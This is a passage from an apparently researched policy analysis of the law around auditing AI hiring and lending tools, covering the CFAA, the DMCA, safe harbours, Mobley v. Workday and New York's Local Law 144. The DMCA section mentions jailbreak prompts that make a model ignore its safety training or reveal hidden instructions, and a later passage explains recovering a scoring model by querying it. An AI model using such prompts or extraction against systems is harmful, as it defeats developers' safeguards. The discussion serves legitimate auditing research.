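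Judge John Bates reasoned that long, changeable terms that few people read give poor warning of what is criminal. If breaking them were a crime, each website would become "its own criminal jurisdiction". He also applied the rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly. In his view, a person accesses a computer without authorisation only by bypassing an "authentication gate", such as a password check. Wilson and Mislove would log in with passwords they had created for their own test accounts, so they would not bypass any such gate.

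Bates did not decide whether the constitutional right to free speech protects such research, or whether a tester who continues after receiving a cease-and-desist letter commits a crime. He also did not rule on using another firm's business details to open an employer account, which Wilson had once done on CareerBuilder. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) pointed out that courts outside the District of Columbia need not follow the decision.

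The U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act nationally. A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money, against his department's rules. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because his login entitled him to retrieve the record. It called the test "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a user either can or cannot enter a given part of a system. The majority warned that the government's broader reading would criminalise embellishing a dating profile.

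However, an essay in Lawfare notes that a footnote in the decision leaves open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contract terms can too. In 2022 the Justice Department reduced the practical risk by announcing that creating fictional accounts on hiring websites does not by itself warrant federal charges. That policy does not bind state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it.

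Companies can also sue under the CFAA, but they must show "damage" or "loss". The Supreme Court linked both terms to technological harms, such as corrupted files. A few hundred ordinary-looking profiles are unlikely to cause such harm, though a company might argue that the cost of investigating them counts as a loss.

### Breach of terms of service

Bates noted that breaking a website's terms could still have consequences in civil law. In November 2022 a federal court in California found that hiQ Labs, a company that analysed LinkedIn profiles, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data automatically and by having contractors use false identities. HiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

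An academic with a few dozen test profiles would cause far less harm than a business built on LinkedIn's data, so damages would probably be small. But a company could also ask a court to stop the test. It is unclear whether a judge would refuse to enforce the terms because the researcher was looking for illegal discrimination.

A company can close a tester's accounts without going to court. After the artist Reid Southen reported that the image generator Midjourney was reproducing copyrighted material, the company banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish his research, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

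Account closures can also distort an audit's results. Suppose a tester creates 100 profiles for each of two groups, and the site's fraud filter removes 5 from one group and 30 from the other. The remaining profiles may no longer be equally qualified, so a difference in their rankings could come from the removals. The tester should report every removal and analyse the groups as originally assigned. If the filter flags one group more often, that may itself be a sign of bias.

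### Bypassing technical protections

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Jonathan Weiss requested one for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters later broadened the request to "AI trustworthiness research".

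The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the exemption, mainly because section 1201's ban on circumvention probably does not apply to such research. Most district courts have held that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user lacks permission. The Office therefore concluded that researchers who open new accounts do not violate section 1201, even if they were previously banned. Staying within a limit on the number of queries is not circumvention either. The Office took a similar view of jailbreak prompts, which are messages worded to make a model ignore its safety training, because the system processes them like any other prompt.

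By this reasoning, the ban would not cover Wilson and Mislove's test accounts, but it might cover breaking into a vendor's server to copy its model.

The Office concluded that the real obstacle is the company's control over its own service. An exemption would not stop a company from closing accounts, and supporters had given no example of research abandoned because of section 1201. The Office also worried that granting an unnecessary exemption would imply that similar testing without one was illegal.

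The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, disagreed. It thought using a jailbreak prompt to extract a model's hidden instructions could violate the ban, and it believed researchers who said the law discouraged them. It also asked the Office to interpret the existing exemption for security research as covering some tests for biased output. The Office declined, partly because nobody had asked to expand that exemption.

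The recommendation is reassuring to researchers, but a court could still read the law differently. The first comments on the next set of proposed exemptions are due by 7 December 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

### Privacy and trade secrets

A sock puppet audit can raise privacy concerns by collecting real people's data, even though its applicants are invented. A site may rank the test profiles among real candidates, and real job seekers may answer a fictitious advertisement.

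In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with the help of volunteers. The company cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but a senior official at the commission replied that the settlement did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. This undercut Facebook's argument, but it did not give the researchers a right to access, and other privacy laws could still apply. Testers can reduce the privacy risk by recording only the positions of their own profiles and deleting any applications from real people.

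Trade secret law generally allows outsiders to study a product to learn how it works, but not to obtain its secrets by "improper means". In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a program that had collected millions of insurance quotes from a website where anyone could get a single quote for free. The court held that taking so many could still be improper, because together they might reproduce a large part of a secret database.

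An auditor who sends a few thousand CVs to measure a gap in selection rates takes much less than that. The active audit by Hartmann and colleagues might look more like copying, because it trains smaller models to imitate the one under test. It is uncertain how closely an imitation would have to match the original to count as copying, or whether it would matter that the auditor never intended to compete with the vendor.

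### What security researchers have that bias testers lack

Security researchers face many of the same laws but have more protection. The Justice Department's 2022 policy directs prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines as testing for or fixing "a security flaw or vulnerability" while avoiding harm to the public. The copyright rules also exempt some security research, if the researcher lawfully acquired the device or has the system owner's permission. Many companies run disclosure programmes that authorise testing within published rules, often with a safe harbour for testers who follow them. Bounties can authorise testing in the same way.

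A biased ranking is not obviously a security flaw, so these protections may not cover someone who tests for bias. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven generative AI developers and found that existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney.

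They proposed that companies make two promises:

- **A legal safe harbour:** the company would not sue good-faith researchers under the CFAA or the DMCA, and would waive any terms of service that prohibit their research. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed period, avoid disrupting the service and leave other people's data alone.
- **A technical safe harbour:** the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any that it wrongly suspended. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal afterwards.

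Both would cover research into any flaw in the system, including bias, but neither could protect a researcher from criminal charges. In 2025, Longpre, Ruth Appel and others repeated the call for safe harbours and proposed a standard form for reporting flaws (Stanford HAI, *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*).

Companies have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat ambiguous. In January 2026 the bug-bounty platform HackerOne (2026) published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for organisations to adopt, separate from its earlier safe harbour for security research. CyberScoop reported that it builds on the Justice Department's policy, and its description refers to unintended outputs "that can impact security outcomes". Lower scores for older applicants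 may not count as such outputs, so a bias tester would need to check the exact wording before relying on the safe harbour.

A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. If a hiring platform runs on OpenAI's model, OpenAI's promise would not stop the platform from suing a tester who created fake applicants there. HackerOne raised a similar problem with the Copyright Office, noting that a developer might take part in a bias bounty while the businesses using its model did not. A hiring platform could protect testers by making its own promise that explicitly covers bias testing.

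### Why companies refuse

Hiring platforms have legitimate reasons to remove fake users. Fictitious jobs waste applicants' time, and fraudsters use false accounts. A platform cannot easily tell a researcher from a fraudster who claims to be one. Advance approval by a university would help, but the company might then recognise the test and change its answers.

Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold records of past applicants than to forbid tests with invented ones. The risk of copying depends on the model and on what it reveals. In a logistic regression with 30 inputs, the score $p$ satisfies

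$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{30}x_{30}$$

A tester who knows the inputs and sees exact scores has only 31 numbers to find, the 30 weights and $b$, so in principle 31 well-chosen queries are enough to recover the whole model. If the provider reveals only acceptances and rejections, copying the model takes far more queries and gives only an approximation. Those decisions are still enough to calculate selection rates, so a provider worried about copying could hide the scores without preventing a basic bias audit.

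Companies also fear that applicants will learn to game the system. If an auditor reports that a certain phrase raises scores, applicants will add it to their CVs. Reporting that a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women doesn't help applicants raise their scores. An auditor could publish the gap and tell the provider privately what causes it.

Liability is harder to deal with, because an accurate audit can give plaintiffs evidence. After the *Sandvig* decision, the employment lawyers Maatman, Oxyer and Waldera warned that such research could support disparate-impact claims, and advised hiring platforms to watch for fake postings and applicants. Giving a company time to fix a flaw before publication would limit future harm but would not remove its liability for past decisions. Companies that expect bad results therefore have the strongest reason to refuse access, so voluntary audits are likely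 to over-represent the better systems.

### Getting evidence through a lawsuit

A rejected applicant who sues can sometimes obtain information that the company would not give a researcher. In discovery, the stage of a US case in which the parties exchange evidence, each side can demand relevant documents and data and question witnesses under oath. The company can object, but trade secrecy does not automatically excuse it from disclosure. Courts often let lawyers and expert witnesses see confidential material while keeping it from the public.

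The best-known case about AI hiring tools is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued the company in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its software. He alleged that its screening tools had a disparate impact by race, age and disability. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He could not see how the software had scored him or anyone else, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found his allegations plausible enough for the case to continue. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent.

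In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. The collective covers applicants aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been denied employment recommendations. Workday suggested that it could include "hundreds of millions" of people. Judge Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" to those affected.

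The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that this provisional step allows discovery about the whole group. Defendants usually then ask the court to break up the collective, and the judge examines more strictly whether its members' claims belong together. The plaintiffs could have difficulty at that stage if employers set up Workday's tools differently, since pooled results can hide or exaggerate disparities in individual jobs.

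In January 2026, Workday argued that federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, but neither binds courts in California, and Judge Lin rejected the argument. In June she also allowed claims under California law to proceed, over Workday's objection that the law did not cover applicants outside California seeking jobs outside the state, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

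In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age-discrimination question. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported that discovery was still under way, nearly three and a half years after Mobley sued. None of these rulings decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

Mobley has also lost potential support from the EEOC, which backed him earlier in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, but they have to pay for the experts who analyse the data.

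Later suits have tried other approaches. In August 2025 Arshon Harper sued an employer, the broadcaster Sirius XM, alleging that its use of iCIMS screening software discriminated against Black applicants. In January 2026 job seekers sued the vendor Eightfold AI under a consumer-reporting law rather than a discrimination law. They argue that its applicant scores are consumer reports, which would entitle applicants to see and dispute them. If they succeed, applicants could check the data behind their scores without first showing that the software is biased.

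## What laws that require bias audits have delivered

A lawsuit like Mobley's can take years to produce evidence, and a voluntary audit needs the company's consent. A law can instead require companies to have their systems audited. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), New York City became the first place in the world to require audits of commercial algorithms when it began enforcing its hiring law in July 2023.

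### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and what it assesses. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but employers do not have to provide one.

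The audit is mostly arithmetic. If the tool sorts candidates into groups such as "interview" and "reject", the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The law does not cover age or disability, two of the grounds in Mobley's suit against Workday.

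The median may be far from the score an applicant needs to get an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 from each group score above the median. The employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, 70 men and 30 women. The published impact ratio is 1.00, but the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Very small groups produce unreliable ratios, but the exemption depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, it would cover a group of 1,900, which by Lehr's rule is enough to detect a gap of about five percentage points. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) object that the exemption leaves out some of the people the law is meant to protect. The damage is limited because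 the summary must still give the excluded group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the ratio.

Under the city's rules, no impact ratio counts as failing. In the rules' invented example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". White applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58 compared with Hispanic applicants, and z is about 2.2, so the figures meet both parts of the test for adverse impact. The employer could publish them and keep using the tool. Applicants could cite the figures in a lawsuit under other laws, which may be the strongest pressure from publication.

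The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so a full year of use could in theory cost up to $546,500.

### Where the audited data come from

The rules generally require data from the tool's use on real candidates, which is better evidence than pymetrics' tests on past players. An auditor may use other test data only if there are too few real cases for a statistically significant audit, and the summary must explain why.

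The rules do not say how recent the data must be or require them to come from New York. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company Eticas.ai sells software for these audits, overstate the problem when they write that companies could use data from anywhere and any period. The two auditors suspect, based on the population figures in some published audits, that the data came from elsewhere. They recommend using only data from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. This would make the results more relevant, but audits would miss more disparities because the samples would be smaller.

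An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from many of a vendor's clients, as long as it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose 20 employers each have 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants. At 19 of them, the tool selects half of each group, but at the 20th it selects 50% of White applicants and 10% of Black applicants. The pooled selection rates are 50% for White applicants and 48% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.96. The 20th employer can publish that ratio, although the ratio for its own applicants is 0.20.

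Pooling different jobs at a single employer can hide disparities in the same way, as the warehouse and finance example showed. The rules set only a minimum, so an auditor could also report the lowest ratio for any job or employer, but no one is required to request that figure.

The law gives auditors no right to query the tool or inspect its code. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say auditors commonly rely on data the client provides. They suggest that regulators choose a small random share of audited systems and run them alongside the developer and auditor to check the data. Even a few checks could discourage cheating, because no provider would know in advance whether its system would be chosen.

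*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to conduct an audit. The auditor can test the system directly, or the client can run the tests and give the auditor evidence that it did so properly. Lam and colleagues, most of whom worked at the auditing firm BABL AI, based their procedure for Local Law 144 on the second approach. They argue that this approach is efficient and that auditors cannot impartially judge their own tests. They acknowledge that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

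Direct testing seems the better choice here. An impact ratio is easy to calculate, so the greater risk is that the client's records are incomplete or false, and an auditor who reviews only the client's evidence could miss this.

### Few published audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). By September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker listed reports from 25 companies, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024.

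These counts measure different things, so they do not show how quickly compliance grew. All of them are small given the estimate, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, that more than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law, which is the problem the title *Null Compliance* refers to. The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the tool's score at 40% and two other criteria at 30% each is covered, but one that weights all three equally is not, even if the tool's score often determines who gets an interview.

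Only the employer knows what weights it uses, and it decides whether the law applies. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that this discretion is one reason for the low numbers. When outsiders find no audit, they cannot tell whether the employer uses no tool, uses one outside the definition, or is breaking the law.

An employer that receives a bad result could also give the tool's score less weight until the law no longer applies, and would then have no duty to publish the audit. The public reports therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, and averaging their impact ratios would not show how biased the tools in use are.

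### Enforcement that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the city council that the department had no special expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described an "education-first approach" and said the department had not received a significant number of complaints.

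A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying. Applicants who never receive a notice may not know that a tool screened them, and those who do complain may not reach the department. The New York State Comptroller, who reviews how public agencies perform, examined the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

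The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditor's independence or the data and methods. Both reviews covered only companies known to have published an audit, not the much larger number that published none.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to monitor the annual deadlines, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding unreported violations, which leaves the largest gap in enforcement open.

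New leadership may change this. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm expects algorithmic decision-making to be one of the department's priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

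### The law judged as a security test

A Local Law 144 audit resembles an annual scan for a few known weaknesses more than a penetration test. The auditor has to calculate the required ratios but does not have to look for other failures, for example by changing names on CVs, checking how the tool treats career breaks, or searching for the job with the worst disparity. The employer does not have to fix what the auditor finds, so the next year's audit may find the same problem again.

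The employer or vendor also chooses the auditor. The rules disqualify anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a significant financial interest in either. But a client can still hire whichever qualified firm it expects to be most lenient. Lam and colleagues list stronger protections that others have proposed, such as government selection of auditors, legal liability for auditors who give false assurances, and limits on selling other services to audit clients.

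Lam and colleagues also argue that an effective external audit needs a definite outcome, such as a pass or fail, so that people can act on it. A compulsory pass mark would make Local Law 144 stricter but also give employers more reason to pool data or avoid falling under the law's definition. The city would probably need to close those gaps first.

The law has some advantages over the voluntary audits described earlier. Its method is public and applies to every covered tool, and auditors must examine combinations of race and sex, which the 2021 audit of pymetrics left out. Outside testers could also use the published reports as a starting point, for example by sending matched CVs to find out why one group had a low ratio.

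### Audit and access duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than New York's law but covers different companies. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. Cen and Alur note that the same auditor cannot serve for more than ten consecutive years, and that a company can be fined up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

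The Act also lets approved researchers request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, including discrimination. A national regulator approves or rejects each request, although the platform can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security. Researchers could use this right to study how LinkedIn, which the EU counts as a very large platform, ranks job seekers. It would not help them study a specialised hiring vendor like pymetrics, or an ordinary lender.

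The EU's AI Act covers such companies because it classes most systems for hiring and assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must assess whether their systems meet requirements such as those on data quality and human oversight, and then monitor the systems in use. For hiring and credit, however, providers can do the assessment themselves. Authorities can demand documentation, but the Act gives outside researchers no right of access like the one in the Digital Services Act.

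The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit systems. Even on the original timetable, they would have applied for only about four months by early December 2026, which is too short to judge their results.

### California and Colorado

California has relied mainly on its existing discrimination law. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that employers remain responsible for discriminatory decisions even if software made them. Legislators were considering new testing and transparency requirements in July 2026.

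Under state rules that took effect in October 2025, a court hearing a discrimination case can consider whether the employer tested its tool, how good the tests were, and what it did about the results. The rules do not require a bias audit, but they reward employers for acting on a bad result, whereas New York's law only requires them to publish it. The weakness is that nobody outside the company might see the tests unless someone sues.

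Colorado's broader 2024 AI law, as passed, required companies that use high-risk systems, including those for hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess each system's impact every year. Companies could do these assessments themselves, and only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, which gave them another session to revise it.

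### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (April 2024) said that existing laws applied to automated systems as they did to other practices. The agencies behind it, including the EEOC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission, warned that unrepresentative data and opaque models could lead to unlawful discrimination.

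A year later, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. According to the order, disparate-impact liability treats unequal outcomes as discrimination even when everyone has had an equal opportunity. It also forces businesses, in the order's view, to consider race and balance their numbers by race to avoid being sued, which is unfair and conflicts with the Constitution. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion on the four-fifths rule later drew on a similar conflict.

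In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It argued in its proposal that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and prohibited some special credit programmes meant to reduce racial and other disparities. The ban had stopped lenders from avoiding Black neighbourhoods when they advertised or opened branches.

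In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, in line with other federal agencies, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued over the changes to Regulation B. Their lawyers include the National Consumer Law Center, which published Rouzer's account. The plaintiffs argue that the old rule banned only practices that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, and that discrimination persists in less visible forms, including in financial products that use AI.

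Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes a similar case about hiring in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that AI can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. In her view, disparate-impact law protects workers of every background by testing whether a screening tool measures what the job requires.

The two sides disagree partly about what employers do when they fear a lawsuit. Critics of the retreat can point out that a disparity alone does not decide a case, since an employer can defend a job-related practice. The government's argument depends more on the cost of that defense. If defending a sound test is expensive enough, an employer may prefer to adjust its results by race. Evidence about how often employers improve their tests and how often they simply balance their numbers by race would help settle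 that disagreement, but not whether the law should require any justification for an unintended disparity.

Some states are trying to replace federal enforcement. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that by early September 2026, California's legislature had passed a bill that would let the state do more to enforce discrimination law in lending and housing. Massachusetts had already used its own authority to reach the settlement with Earnest.

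### How the retreat changes the incentive to test

A company has a financial reason to look for bias if finding it early costs less than waiting for someone else to find it. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has an unlawful disparity. If it does, a regulator has a 30% chance of discovering it, which would cost the lender $10 million. The expected cost is $0.20 \times 0.30 \times 10$ million, or $600,000, so a $200,000 test that would reliably find and fix the problem is worth buying. If the chance of discovery falls to 5%, the expected cost falls to $100,000 and the test no longer pays for itself.

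Lenders have probably lost more of this incentive than employers. Black and colleagues' interviewees said that regulators' examinations influenced their testing more than lawsuits did. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later overturns it. So even if the groups suing over Regulation B win, that might do little for people who were refused loans in the meantime. Lenders still have to consider state law, and mortgage lenders also face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

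Employers face more ongoing risk because workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. But an employer that adjusts its model to reduce a racial disparity may now worry more about a disparate-treatment claim. A cautious employer might respond by testing under its lawyers' supervision and keeping the results confidential, or by not testing at all.

The effect on outside testing is less clear. Weaker liability could make some companies more willing to share data, because they would be less afraid of creating evidence for plaintiffs. But it also gives outsiders less to bargain with, since a promise not to sue, like the one in Upstart's agreement, would be worth less to a lender today. Companies that face private lawsuits or state regulators still risk creating evidence against themselves, but they are under less federal pressure to test, so fewer of them will probably invite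 outsiders in unless a state requires it.
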